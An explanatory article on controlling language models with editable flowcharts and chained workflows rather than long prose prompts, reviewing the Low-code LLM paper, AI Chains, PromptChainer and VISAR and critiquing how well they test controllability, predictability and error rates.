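# Controlling a language model with an editable flowchart instead of a long prompt

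## Prompts, workflows and what it means to control a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a person supplies is the prompt. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) defines prompts as natural-language descriptions of a task. Companies that build a product on a model usually write part of the prompt in advance. This part, the system prompt, gives the model standing instructions before a conversation begins, for example about the assistant's purpose, its tone and the requests it must refuse.

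Many of these instructions describe a procedure. A refund assistant, for example, has to ask for one thing, check another and then choose between outcomes. The author can describe the procedure in ordinary prose, as a free-form prompt, or set it out as a workflow, with separate steps, an order and conditions for moving between them. A flowchart is a workflow drawn as a diagram or written in a text notation for diagrams. Experimental results conflict on how much the choice between prose and a workflow matters, and sometimes on which works better.

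Workflows, in a sense, came before long prompts. Mao and Chen (2026) recall in *IFHierBench* that early models could handle only short prompts, so developers split a task into small steps and wrote ordinary code to pass results from one step to the next. As models improved, developers moved the whole task into a single long prompt. Interest in flowcharts is partly a reaction to how hard those long prompts are to maintain.

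### Why long prose instructions are hard to control

When a model gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which part of the prompt to change. Wu and her co-authors made this point about the models of 2022, and developers have continued to make it. In interviews for *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), developers called prompts "finicky" and "fragile", and one described a minor update of the underlying model that broke nearly all of a team's prompts. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) found that people undid and redid the same edits, and made several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

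Some prompt edits have no effect. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, collected 1,262 prompt changes from open-source software and looked for projects where they could run the prompt before and after a documented change. Only seven had usable tests. The change had its intended effect in four projects and no effect in two. In the seventh, it changed the output in a way the developer had not intended. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail, but the shortage of tests means that most of these developers had no ready way to find out whether an edit had worked.

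Wording is a separate difficulty because two prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that no phrasing is always best. In tests on four models, 54% of the variation in results for individual cases came from the interaction between the phrasing and the case, so a rewording that helps with one customer's message may hurt with another's. More encouragingly, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with better average results were also less sensitive to small changes of style.

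An edit can also affect something it wasn't meant to change. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) studied an assistant that scores job advertisements against a candidate's CV, using a prompt made of several text files joined together. They added an irrelevant job category to one file and measured a score that depends on a different file. Over 12 advertisements, with three runs each, the score rose by an average of 0.17 on a five-point scale. The shift was small, changed none of the final recommendations, and was measured in one system running one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Neither adding 200 lines about judging recipes nor rearranging the headings had a detectable effect. The result is still worth taking seriously because a language model relates every part of its input to every other part. A heading can signal that two sections are separate, but it doesn't prevent one from affecting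 how the model applies the other.

A prompt can also contain too many rules for a model to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as words to avoid or an exact closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Rules nested inside other rules are even harder to follow. Mao and Chen gave models requirements for a document, for sections within it and for items within those sections. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, met all of them in 86.7% of prompts without nesting, 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. These requirements concerned the form of a text rather than a procedure, but a condition inside another condition in a paragraph of instructions is nested in much the same way.

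### One refund rule, written twice

Suppose a small online shop gives its assistant this system prompt:

> You handle refunds for our shop. Be warm and keep it short. Get the order number first. We refund orders within 30 days of delivery. You can refund orders of £100 or less yourself, but pass customers with larger orders or late requests to a colleague. Never argue. If someone is unsure about sending an item back, mention that they have 30 days to decide.

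The shop now shortens the refund period to 14 days. The owner changes the number in the fourth sentence but overlooks the last sentence, so a customer who writes on day 20 may get either answer. Tafreshipour and colleagues found the same mistake in a real project, where a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but a later line of the prompt still had 400. They confirmed 15 edits that had introduced a contradiction, so the problem does occur in practice, but it was not common among the cases their partly automatic search found.

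Here is the same procedure as a workflow of five steps.

| Step | What the assistant does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Ask for the order number and look up the order | Step 2 |
| 2 | Check the delivery date | 30 days ago or less: step 3. Otherwise: step 5 |
| 3 | Check the order total | £100 or less: step 4. Otherwise: step 5 |
| 4 (end) | Refund the order and confirm the amount | – |
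| 5 (end) | Pass the customer to a colleague | – |

Mathematically, this is a directed graph, which consists of nodes (the steps) and arrows that each lead from one node to another. A workflow adds a start node, one or more end nodes, and branch conditions wherever a step has more than one exit. These conditions, which some papers call jump logic, determine which step comes next. To avoid ambiguity, exactly one condition must hold at each branching step, whatever the customer's case. Arrows may also lead back to an earlier step, for instance to ask again when an order number is wrong.

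*Test, then Route* (2026) breaks a conditional instruction into a test and two possible actions. In one example, the model should flag an order if the total exceeds a limit and approve it otherwise. Separating the test from the actions helps find faults, because a model can misjudge the test, or judge it correctly and still take the wrong action.

To shorten the refund period in the table, the owner changes one number in step 2. The layout also reveals a gap that was hard to see in the paragraph. Step 1 has only one exit, so there is no provision for a customer who has lost the order number. However, "be warm" and "never argue" apply throughout and belong to no step. A flowchart makes it easy to keep each rule in one place, but the owner still has to do it. If the owner writes the friendly reminder about 30 days into the text of some step, the old contradiction returns.

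### Three changes that often come together

Moving the shop from the paragraph to the table can change three things, and each can change without the others.

The editing surface is what a person sees and changes, such as a text box, a form or a diagram. Software could let the owner drag boxes and arrows, then turn the result back into a paragraph for the model. The owner would work quite differently, but the model would still receive prose.

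The model may read its instructions as prose, a numbered list, program code or a notation for diagrams. An owner who types the table into the old text box changes only the format of the instructions.

Something must also keep track of the current step. With a long prompt, the model does this itself by working out from the conversation how far it has got. Alternatively, a program outside the model, called an orchestrator, stores the current step and gives the model only the instructions for that step. The instructions can be prose in either case.

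When a study changes several of these at once, readers cannot tell which of them produced the result. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned phrases such as "funny" or "3 paragraphs" into sliders and menus. Its 12 participants came closer to the text they wanted than with ordinary prompting, and felt more in control. But the system also altered the model's next-word probabilities, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the sliders and menus alone. Tools that let people edit chains of model calls as diagrams raise a similar problem.

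Eliav's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of format, because it presented the same rules as a formatted list, plain lines, prose or a table. At 40 and 80 rules, four of the five models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of their plain-line result when given prose or a table. The fifth, Gemini Flash, scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain lines at 40 rules, often because it returned a fragment of its internal checking instead of an essay. Format can therefore matter a lot for a particular model even if it hardly matters on average. However, Eliav's rules had no branches, so the result may not carry over to workflows.

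### How a workflow reaches the model

The simplest way to make a model follow a workflow is in-context execution, which means putting the whole workflow in the prompt and relying on the model to track the current step. The shop pastes the table into the prompt, and any edit takes effect from the next conversation.

With an orchestrator, the program records that a customer has reached step 2 and sends the model only what that step requires. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a wider shift towards this arrangement, in which developers fix the permitted moves between steps and the model makes the local decisions. Some branch conditions don't need a model. For example, one line of ordinary code can compare a delivery date with today's. For a condition like "the customer sounds distressed", the orchestrator has to make a routing call, an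 extra request in which a model chooses the branch. Sending one step at a time also keeps the other steps' instructions out of the model's input, which should limit the kind of interference that Lin and Liu measured, though orchestrators can fail in other ways.

The remaining way is training, in which developers can collect conversations that follow the workflow and adjust the model's internal parameters until it behaves likewise. Arunkumar and colleagues contrast these permanent changes with instructions that exist only in the prompt. Permanence is a drawback for the shop, because going from 30 days to 14 would mean preparing new examples and training again.

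### Four things to measure

Controllability is how reliably a change in the instructions produces the intended change in behaviour. The shop could measure it by running a set of test conversations under the old rule and then the new one. Customers between day 15 and day 30 should now get a different outcome, and those at day 5 or day 40 should not. The test needs both groups because an edit that changes every answer has an effect but doesn't show control.

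Predictability is how well a person can tell beforehand what the model will do, including on repeated runs. It can be measured directly by having people forecast the outcome and scoring their forecasts. Repeating the same task is easier and measures part of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency across repeated runs: whether the result is the same, whether the model takes a similar path to it, and whether the cost stays steady. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes a stricter measure, how often all of k repeated trials succeed. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, independently on each run, gets all five of five runs right only 59% of the time. (The same work uses "predictability" to mean whether a system is right when it is confident.) A consistent assistant can still be unpredictable. For example, one that refuses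 every refund requested on exactly day 30 is consistent, but its owner would not expect the refusals.

Adherence is the share of prescribed steps, questions or branches that the model follows. Mao and Chen report two versions of this score, the share of instructions followed across all prompts and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. At the deepest nesting, GPT-5.5 scored 66.9% on the first measure and 35.3% on the second, so an adherence figure means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. The scoring method also matters, and it depends on the instruction. Code can check whether a reply contains a required word, but judging whether the assistant was warm takes a human rater or an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output against a rubric and also makes mistakes.

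The error rate is the share of results that are wrong, where a result can be a single step or a whole conversation. It differs from adherence because an assistant that follows a bad flowchart perfectly will still often be wrong.

### How small errors add up

A conversation that properly ends in a refund takes six correct decisions: asking for the order number, reading the delivery date, choosing the branch, reading the total, choosing the next branch, and paying the right amount. If n decisions are independent and each is right with probability p, the probability that all are right is pⁿ. At 98% per decision, that gives 0.98⁶, or about 0.89, so roughly one conversation in nine contains a mistake.

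Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of finishing without an error drops to a given level s. For a 50% chance, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can manage.

Real errors are rarely independent. With an average accuracy of 98% across six decisions, the share of flawless conversations could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. It would be 98% if every mistake fell on the same 2% of customers, perhaps those who write confusingly, and 88% if no conversation contained more than one mistake. The formula's 89% is therefore close to the minimum.

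The true figure can also fall below pⁿ if steps get harder as a run goes on, even when there have been no mistakes. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) argues that one early misreading can lower the figure by setting off a cascade. But if p comes from testing steps one at a time, a cascade alone can't do this, because the run has already failed at the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues found evidence that steps do get harder. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when the researchers supplied an error-free history. Histories with errors lowered accuracy further, except for models that reason at length before answering. Eliav's essays are further evidence. Sonnet 5's 94% with ten rules implies about 99.4% per rule. At that constant rate, 60% of its essays with 80 rules should have been flawless, but none were.

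An assistant can also correct its mistakes, a possibility that pⁿ leaves out. For example, it may look again when a customer objects that the parcel came last week. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and failed for good. In an example with invented parameters, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 at each step, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The paper also examines 95 actual failed runs of systems made up of several models. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes every run that recovered.

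A workflow can raise or lower all of these quantities. Shorter instructions at each step may raise p, and a fixed checkpoint gives someone a chance to notice an error. If ordinary code makes the shop's two comparisons, the model makes four decisions instead of six, and at 98% each the chance of a flawless conversation rises from 0.89 to 0.92. If the orchestrator instead adds two routing calls to the original six decisions, the chance falls to 0.85. Each of the eight decisions would then have to be right 98.5% of the time to bring the chance back to 0.89.

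## Low-code LLM: editing a flowchart for an essay, a hotel assistant and a résumé helper

In April 2023, *Low-code LLM*, a paper by Cai, Mao and ten colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, proposed a way to get the effect of a long prompt without writing one. A model drafts a workflow for the task, software draws it as a flowchart, and the user corrects the flowchart. A model then does the task, using the corrected version as its instructions. The name comes from low-code programming, in which people build software mostly by arranging blocks on a screen, as children do in Scratch.

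They complained that in ordinary prompting, users see their request and the model's response but nothing in between. If a long essay comes out wrong, users can only reword the request and try again. With a flowchart, they can inspect and correct the plan before the model starts writing. Microsoft promoted the idea in stronger terms, in a company video quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Researchers Tackle Low-Code LLMs* (2023), which says users can "easily control large language models to work according to your ideas". The conference version, by Cai, Mao and colleagues (2024), appeared among the system demonstrations at NAACL, a major conference on language technology. That category is for working software, and its papers often contain little experimental testing.

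### From a short request to an editable chart

The user begins with a brief description of the task. It goes to the Planning LLM, which in the published system was gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. Its standing instructions require it to write a "standard operating procedure" and to leave the task itself alone. Each line has to follow this pattern:

```
STEP 1: [Step Name] [Step Description] [[[If ...][Jump to STEP...]][...]]
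```

The last group of brackets holds the jump logic. If it is empty, the next step in the list follows. In this notation, the second step of the shop's refund procedure would be:

```
STEP 2: [Check delivery date] [Look up when the order arrived] [[[If over 30 days ago][Jump to STEP 5]]]
```

The owner only has to write down the exception, because a customer within the 30 days moves on to step 3 by default. This default keeps workflows short, but the refund procedure has two possible endings, and the notation has no symbol for an end. The assistant pays the refund in step 4 and passes the customer to a colleague in step 5, so if it followed the steps literally, it would do both. To prevent this, the owner would have to add "the conversation ends here" to the description of step 4. Two conditions on the same line can also both be true, and the published instructions contain no rule for which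 one to follow.

The pattern is rigid because the software can draw the boxes and arrows only if the brackets are in the right places. For the same reason, the instructions forbid the model to add any other words and require its reply to start with "STEP". The instruction template in the paper's appendix does not follow the format exactly, since it lists the first condition twice and leaves a bracket unclosed.

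Once the chart is on the screen, the user has six operations, all of which need only clicking, dragging or typing into a box:

- add or remove a step
- change a step's name or description
- add or remove jump logic
- change the order of the steps
- extend a step into a more detailed sub-workflow
- regenerate the workflow, or confirm it

Extending and regenerating send a new request to the Planning LLM, so the user cannot predict the exact result. The other edits change the chart exactly as the user specifies. Together they cover the repairs the refund procedure needed, including a branch at step 1 for customers without an order number.

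Steps are easier to insert in a diagram than in the bracketed text. If the owner adds a step near the top in the text, every later step gets a new number, and each "jump to step 5" has to become "jump to step 6". In a diagram, the arrow stays attached to its box, so software can renumber the jumps automatically. But the boxes still contain ordinary prose. Someone who types "be generous with loyal customers" into a step description has written a small free-form prompt, so it's still uncertain how a model will interpret it.

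### The drunk-driving essay

The paper's worked example starts from a request for an essay titled "Drunk Driving As A Social Issue". The Planning LLM drafted four steps, and the user then asked it to extend step 3. The result, with the descriptions shortened, was this:

| Step | Name | What to do | Jump logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | Collect statistics, causes and effects | – |
| 2 | Outline | Arrange the material into an introduction, body and conclusion | If materials are lacking, go to step 1 |
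| 3 | Write | Define the problem, discuss its causes and effects, and stress its importance | – |
| 3.1 | Write the introduction | Give the background and the essay's purpose | – |
| 3.2 | Write the body | Cover causes and effects, with any relevant statistics or research | – |
| 3.3 | Write the conclusion | Sum up and stress the importance of the issue | – |
| 4 | Proofread | Check spelling and punctuation | – |

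The only branch loops from outlining back to research, so a writer whose notes are thin goes back for more and then outlines again. The workflow doesn't limit the number of rounds or define "lacking". A program that had to test the condition would need both a limit and a definition, though a human writer hardly would.

To extend step 3, the Planning LLM received the earlier exchange and instructions to keep the new steps consistent with the old ones without repeating them. It partly failed, because the original step 3 remains above its three sub-steps and both levels describe the content of the introduction, body and conclusion. A user who wants an essay about effects alone might edit step 3.2 and forget that step 3 still includes causes. This is the same kind of mistake as the leftover 30 days in the shop's paragraph, but here the tool itself produced the duplicate.

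Extending also creates nesting, which Mao and Chen found hard even for GPT-5.5. More detail lets the user control more of the flowchart, but the model can also make more mistakes.

The essay was an easy task for the planner, because its instructions already contained a similar plan. The sample workflow in those instructions goes from brainstorming to research to writing, and returns to brainstorming if ideas run short. A sample extension splits the writing step into a title, a body and a conclusion, with a jump from the body back to research if material is lacking. The draft workflow for an essay on drunk driving needed only modest changes to this pattern. The example is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would plan something unfamiliar, such as a hotel's procedure for a double booking.

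### What the executing model receives

When the user confirms the chart, the software converts it back into text and puts that text in the prompt of the Executing LLM, which is also gpt-3.5-turbo. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the system as a programming tool in *An Empirical Study on Low-Code Programming using Traditional vs Large Language Model Support*, and likewise described the visual workflow being converted into natural language and passed directly to the model.

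Low-code LLM uses in-context execution. The prompt explains the bracket notation, gives the overall task as background, and tells the model to follow the procedure strictly. No program outside the model stores the current step, tests a condition or stops an answer that skips ahead.

The model receives only text, not the diagram. Someone who typed the same text into an ordinary chat window, with the same surrounding instructions and settings, could expect the same range of answers. The diagram can therefore improve the output only by helping the user write better instructions. It may also save time, which would be useful even if the output were no better.

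The chart shows what the user has asked for, but the model may do something else. Cai and colleagues therefore overstate one of the benefits they list, that users gain "a clear understanding of how LLMs execute tasks". Checking whether the model followed the chart is harder because the prompt also forbids the Executing LLM to show the person any steps or intermediate results. The prompt states this rule both before and after the workflow, and the reason given is that this person does not know about the procedure and would find it confusing.

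The rule makes sense for a hotel guest, but when a guest gets the wrong answer, the manager cannot tell from the transcript whether the model misjudged a condition or took the wrong branch. The transcript also contains no note such as "step 3 finished", so on its next turn the model must infer its position in the flowchart from the visible messages alone.

The rule has a stranger effect in the essay case, because the reader is the same person who edited the chart. The workflow calls for research, an outline, a draft and a proofread, but the user is supposed to receive only the essay. The model therefore has no written notes or outline to check for gaps, and no separate draft to correct. The paper describes no search tool, so any statistics must come from the model's training. A person could follow the drunk-driving chart literally, but gpt-3.5-turbo produced its answer word by word without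 reasoning at length first, so for it the chart works more as a description of the desired essay. Step 3.2 can still shape the body, since it names the topics to cover, but the arrow from outline to research probably has very little effect.

The method suits a conversation better than an essay. An instruction to ask for the dates of a stay produces a visible message, and the guest's reply supplies the information needed for the next branch. The hotel and résumé demonstrations therefore show more about how the model follows a workflow than the essay does, even though the essay is the paper's main illustration.

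### Four demonstrations

Cai and colleagues tried the system on four cases. For each one, they show the user's requirements, the short initial request, the drafted flowchart, the user's edits and the final output. They mark the edits in red and highlight the corresponding passages of the output.

In the essay case, the user edited the flowchart to specify ideas and a structure, and the finished text reflected those choices. The paper calls the result "very controllable and highly aligned with users' writing plans". It concedes that an ordinary prompt could achieve something similar, but argues that the user would have to write a complex prompt and revise it heavily. The claimed advantage is therefore that the flowchart takes less effort, though the study did not time anyone or count the revisions.

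In the programming case, the user acted as a software architect and put an object-oriented design into the flowchart. Such a design divides a system into objects, each with its own data and functions, and sets out how they relate. ChatGPT had designed the objects poorly without the edited workflow, but it produced code that the researchers judged correct when it was given the workflow. This is the clearest before-and-after contrast in the paper, although the architect's edits supplied the good design that had been missing. The case shows that gpt-3.5-turbo could turn an expert's design into code when it received the design as steps, but a paragraph containing the same design might have worked equally well.

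For the hotel service, the user played a manager who sets out how a virtual assistant should deal with guests. Cai and colleagues report that the assistant's behaviour closely matched the edited chart, and that how it communicates is difficult to control without one. They also expect fewer errors and less misbehaviour, because the manager has defined the logic in advance.

In the hotel example, unlike the essay and the code, the person who edits the chart is not the person who talks to the model. The manager has to set rules for conversations that haven't happened yet, so he or she can't read and fix the output the way an essay writer can fix a single essay. Suppose the chart has the assistant ask for the dates of a stay before it quotes a price, and a guest opens with "How much is a double room, and can I bring my dog?" The model might ask for the dates, quote a price at once, or answer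 the question about the dog and lose track of where it is in the chart. The manager can't tell from one successful conversation how often each of these would happen.

For the résumé helper, a human resources expert enters advice about preparing a résumé, and the model uses the workflow to coach a job seeker through writing one. The job seeker benefits from the expert's experience without seeing the procedure. Cai and colleagues report that the model strictly followed the expert's workflow. They suggest psychological counselling, medical diagnosis and practice interviews as similar uses, but did not test any of them. The hotel and résumé cases are weak evidence for a medical use, because skipping a question during a diagnosis could hide a dangerous symptom, while skipping one here may only weaken a résumé.

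The team also used the method to write the paper. Visual Studio Magazine, citing the project's code repository, reported that GPT-4 outlined the framework, the researchers added ideas and refined the workflow's structure, and GPT-4 then generated the text. The magazine remarked that the model still needed human help, which the method is designed to include.

### Did the users gain control?

All four demonstrations succeeded, but they don't establish a success rate. In a random sample of four tasks, a system that works only 47% of the time would succeed in all four about one time in twenty. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the system's benefits, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample would be. The paper contains no user study, repeated runs or error rate.

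The users' edits plausibly influenced the output. The highlighted passages correspond to the red parts of the charts, and it would be surprising if such detailed instructions had no effect. But controllability also requires that an edit leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Cai and colleagues show the output from an edited chart but don't check what else the edit may have changed.

The abstract describes the responses as "more controllable and stable". Stability has even less support because nobody repeated the runs, and nobody tried to predict the assistant's behaviour from its chart. Testing the claim of fewer errors would require counting errors with and without the system, ideally on conversations the researchers had not used to develop the chart.

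The comparison with ordinary prompting also changes several things at once. The ordinary prompt is a short request with little information, while the confirmed flowchart gives the model a detailed plan, the user's preferences and sometimes an expert's knowledge, all in a new format. Any of these could explain a better result. In the programming case, the added knowledge seems the most likely explanation.

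A fairer experiment would give three groups of users the same task. One group would write an ordinary prompt, another would edit the Planning LLM's draft as plain text, and the third would edit the same draft as a flowchart. Comparing the two editing groups would show the effect of the diagram, and comparing the prompt writers with the text editors would show the effect of the draft. To find out whether the brackets matter, the researchers could rewrite the finished workflows as prose with the same content and run both versions many times. Later researchers have tested formats on actual workflows.

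Some of these measurements are easy to make. *InstructPipe* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a language model drafts a diagram of a machine-learning program and the user continues working on it in a visual editor. In its evaluation, users needed 81.1% fewer interactions to select and connect the parts than when they built the diagram from scratch. This figure measures effort rather than the quality of the result, and the baseline is building a diagram by hand, not writing a prompt. Still, a similar count for Low-code LLM, comparing edits to the flowchart with revisions to a prompt, would have tested the claim that the flowchart saves work.

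The four cases used gpt-3.5-turbo, and more recent models are better at following instructions. With a newer model, the hotel assistant would probably keep to its chart more reliably, but it would also be better at following a manager's paragraph, so we can't tell from these cases whether the flowchart's advantage would grow, shrink or disappear.

Later writing nevertheless repeats the claim as if it were established. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (2025), describing existing low-code tools, states in almost the same words as the 2023 abstract that dragging and connecting modules "provides more controllable and stable responses from LLM agents". The paper then addresses a different problem, that an arrow in such a tool usually shows only that one module runs after another or passes data to it. Users of the proposed system therefore declare which elements cause which. In the refund procedure,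 for example, the arrow from the delivery date to the order total shows the order of the two checks, but the date has no effect on the total.

### The limits that Cai and colleagues report

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow increases the user's cognitive load, since a person who once typed a sentence now has to read a whole workflow, understand it and decide what to change. The extra effort would hardly be worthwhile for a short email. It makes more sense for the hotel, where a manager edits the chart once and the assistant may use it in thousands of conversations.

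The user also needs to know the subject well enough to notice what is wrong with the draft. An experienced manager may see that the hotel assistant never asks about accessibility, but a new employee may approve the same chart because it looks complete. In later experiments, users sometimes made a good plan worse.

A poor draft makes more work for the user. Cai and colleagues observed workflows that were too sketchy or too detailed, and replies that broke the required format and could disrupt the software's next stage. In rare cases an extended step repeated or contradicted the rest of the chart, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid this. They recommend regenerating the workflow, correcting the format with ordinary code, and waiting for better models. Code can detect a missing bracket every time, but it cannot easily detect that steps 3 and 3.2 describe different essays. If the workflow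 is regenerated, the user has to read a new draft from the beginning, and it may have other faults.

According to the paper, such problems were "very rare" in the experiments, but it doesn't give the number of problems or attempts. All the specific failures it lists occur while the model is drafting the workflow or the user is editing it. The list doesn't include cases where the user confirms a good flowchart and the Executing LLM then doesn't follow it. This may be the most serious failure for the hotel manager, because a guest would see it first and the chart on the manager's screen would still look correct.

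## Writing with editable chains and diagrams instead of a text box

Low-code LLM's four demonstrations did not include a controlled comparison, but Wu and colleagues had run one on a similar tool a year before the paper appeared. They asked 20 employees of a large software company to do a writing task twice, once by typing prompts into a text box and once with what they called a chain. A chain divides a task into steps, gives each step its own prompt, and passes the output of each step to the next. On screen it looked like a small flowchart. Users could open any step and change its prompt or correct the model's output.

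Participants knew that both interfaces ran on the same model, Google's LaMDA, which was roughly equivalent to GPT-3. A chain is a workflow with an orchestrator, so the model never reads the flowchart, unlike in Low-code LLM. The chain therefore differed from the text box in both what people edited and what kept track of the steps, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

### How an edit stays in one place

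In one of the two tasks, participants received blunt feedback on a talk by an imaginary presenter called Alex, who had too much text on the slides, no clear structure and no engagement with the audience. They had to turn it into a friendly paragraph with one to three concrete suggestions for each problem. When the researchers put the whole task into a single prompt, the model's paragraph was impersonal and lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. The chain had three steps:

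1. Split the feedback into a list of problems.
2. Ask for suggestions, with a separate request to the model for each problem.
3. Combine the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

A user who dislikes the advice about slides can rewrite it by hand, or change the prompt for that problem and run it again. The advice about structure and audience stays the same, because it came from other requests and the program has stored it. Three participants praised being able to "freeze" a result they liked while they worked on the next step. Nine felt more willing to make changes because they didn't have to worry about side effects elsewhere.

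A text box has no such protection. One participant tried to rebuild the chain there by adding each problem and its suggestions to the same prompt, and became "very nervous to edit anything". A more careful user could have started a fresh prompt for each problem and kept the answers in a separate document, but the chain's software separates the prompts and stores the answers automatically.

Each step can also have its own settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Four participants raised the temperature for brainstorming and lowered it for translation. None of them did this in the text box, where one recalled leaving the temperature high throughout.

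The protection ends at step 3, however, because the request that writes the final paragraph contains every suggestion. A change to the advice about slides can alter the wording of the whole paragraph, even if the other suggestions are frozen. Four participants said they were unsure how a change to one entry would affect the final result, and that the text box at least showed them the effect directly. By the definition used here, the chain may have made the process more controllable without making the result more predictable.

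### What changed for the 20 participants

The other task was to make at least ten English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Its chain listed situations a traveller might face, wrote English sentences for each, and translated them. Each participant did one of the two tasks with both interfaces, spending up to 25 minutes on each, and the researchers balanced which interface came first.

| Measure | Chain | Text box |
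|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1–7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Felt helped to think the task through (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Satisfied that the result met the goal (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 36% | 51% |
| Edits that refined existing text | 77% | 41% |
| Average time | 14.6 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

All of these differences except the one in time were statistically significant. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a real two-minute delay.

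The rating for control records how far people agreed that they felt in control and could steer the system towards the goal. Nobody counted how often an edit had the effect they intended. The logs are closer to a measure of behaviour. With the chain, people were less likely to rerun a prompt unchanged to get another random output, though they still did so in more than a third of cases. They also threw away the model's output less often: 18% of their edits in the chain undid what the model had just written, compared with 45% in the text box.

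The study tested quality better than it tested control. Two people who had not taken part compared each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced each one. One preferred the chain's result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%), and the other in 16 (80%).

The study's main figures concern editing the prompts and text within fixed steps, not redrawing the flowchart, because the researchers designed both chains and asked participants to keep to them at first. Participants could change the structure only at the end. Fifteen suggested at least one change, and 11 of them built and ran one. Most participants could evidently redraw a simple chain, but the study has no figures on whether their versions worked better.

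The researchers' design of the chain may explain much of the gain in quality. Four of the ten people who made flashcards used the text box only as a translator, although their sample prompts showed that the model could also write English sentences. The chain included a step for brainstorming situations, so nobody had to think of asking for that, and the cards covered more varied topics. An extra group given the text box and the same list of steps on paper would have helped test this explanation.

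LaMDA was also bad at tasks with several parts, which made it easy for a chain to improve the results. A model from 2026 could probably write Alex's paragraph well from a single prompt, so I expect the difference in quality to be smaller now. Being able to keep one piece of text while changing another doesn't depend on the model's weakness in the same way.

### Building a chain from nothing

In a companion study, *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when people have to build the chain themselves. They worked for three months with two software engineers and three designers, and found that much of the trouble arises between the steps. A model's output has no fixed format, while the next step may need a list, a single word or a yes or no. A small change to a prompt's wording can also change the output's format by accident. If a prompt that used to produce short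 phrases now produces a numbered list, the next step may not be able to use it, so an edit to one step can break the whole chain.

Bad content also passes from one step of a chain to the next. PromptChainer, the editor that the team built in response, lets users test a single step on sample inputs, run the whole chain and inspect each step's output, or pause the chain to correct a result before passing it on. Pausing to make corrections is a manual version of the checkpoint discussed earlier.

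Four people at Google, three designers and a developer, then each used the editor to build an idea of their own. All four succeeded within an hour-long session, with chains of five or six steps on average. Two of the chains had branches. One sorted product features into "high end", "discount" and "generic", and sent each kind to a different prompt for writing the description. This is encouraging, but the participants had drafted their prompts beforehand and chosen tasks they expected to split well into steps, and the study didn't compare the editor with a text box.

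One chain wrote a story by producing three outlines, letting the user choose and refine one, writing a paragraph for each point, and joining the paragraphs. The story began with a character called Morris who hates eating flies, but ended by suggesting that nothing tasted as good as flies. The model had written each paragraph in a separate request, without seeing the others. Separate requests keep an edit from affecting other parts of the story, but they also make contradictions like this one more likely.

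The same user wanted the story to finish with "The End" and added those words to the outline as the last point. The next step expanded them into a paragraph that repeated "The End" over and over. With some help, the user removed the point and added a final step in ordinary code that attached the two words. In a chain, the user has to work out which step should add a piece of text as well as what the text should contain.

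### An argument drawn as a tree

Essays need connections between paragraphs at least as much as stories do. *VISAR* (Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a writing assistant that shows an essay's argument as a tree next to the text. The tree contains the essay's claims, whereas the chart for the drunk-driving essay listed things for a writer to do. Key aspects, discussion points, counterarguments and evidence appear below the main argument, and the label on each arrow shows whether one box elaborates, supports or attacks another. The tree has no branch conditions because it describes a text, not a procedure.

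For example, when a writer selects the claim that universities should require courses outside a student's own field, the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, suggests aspects such as a well-rounded education or preparation for a career. The writer picks some of these, gets suggestions for specific points under each, and picks again. The software then adds the choices to the tree and drafts a passage for each box. The writer can drag a box to another branch, change its relationship to the box above, or edit the passage directly.

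If the writer changes a claim, its evidence may no longer fit. VISAR follows the arrows down from the claim and offers to update each dependent passage in turn. This is an advantage over a plain document, where the shop owner in the earlier example changed one "30 days" and missed the other. But it only works for dependencies in the tree, and a claim may also affect a paragraph on a different branch.

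The researchers tested VISAR by having 12 students at an American university plan three essays, with 20 minutes for each. The students used a plain editor without AI for one, an editor with a simple link to gpt-3.5-turbo for another, and VISAR for the third. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated VISAR the most effective for producing, organising and checking the parts of an argument, but somewhat harder to use than the other two, which is unsurprising given how many more features it has.

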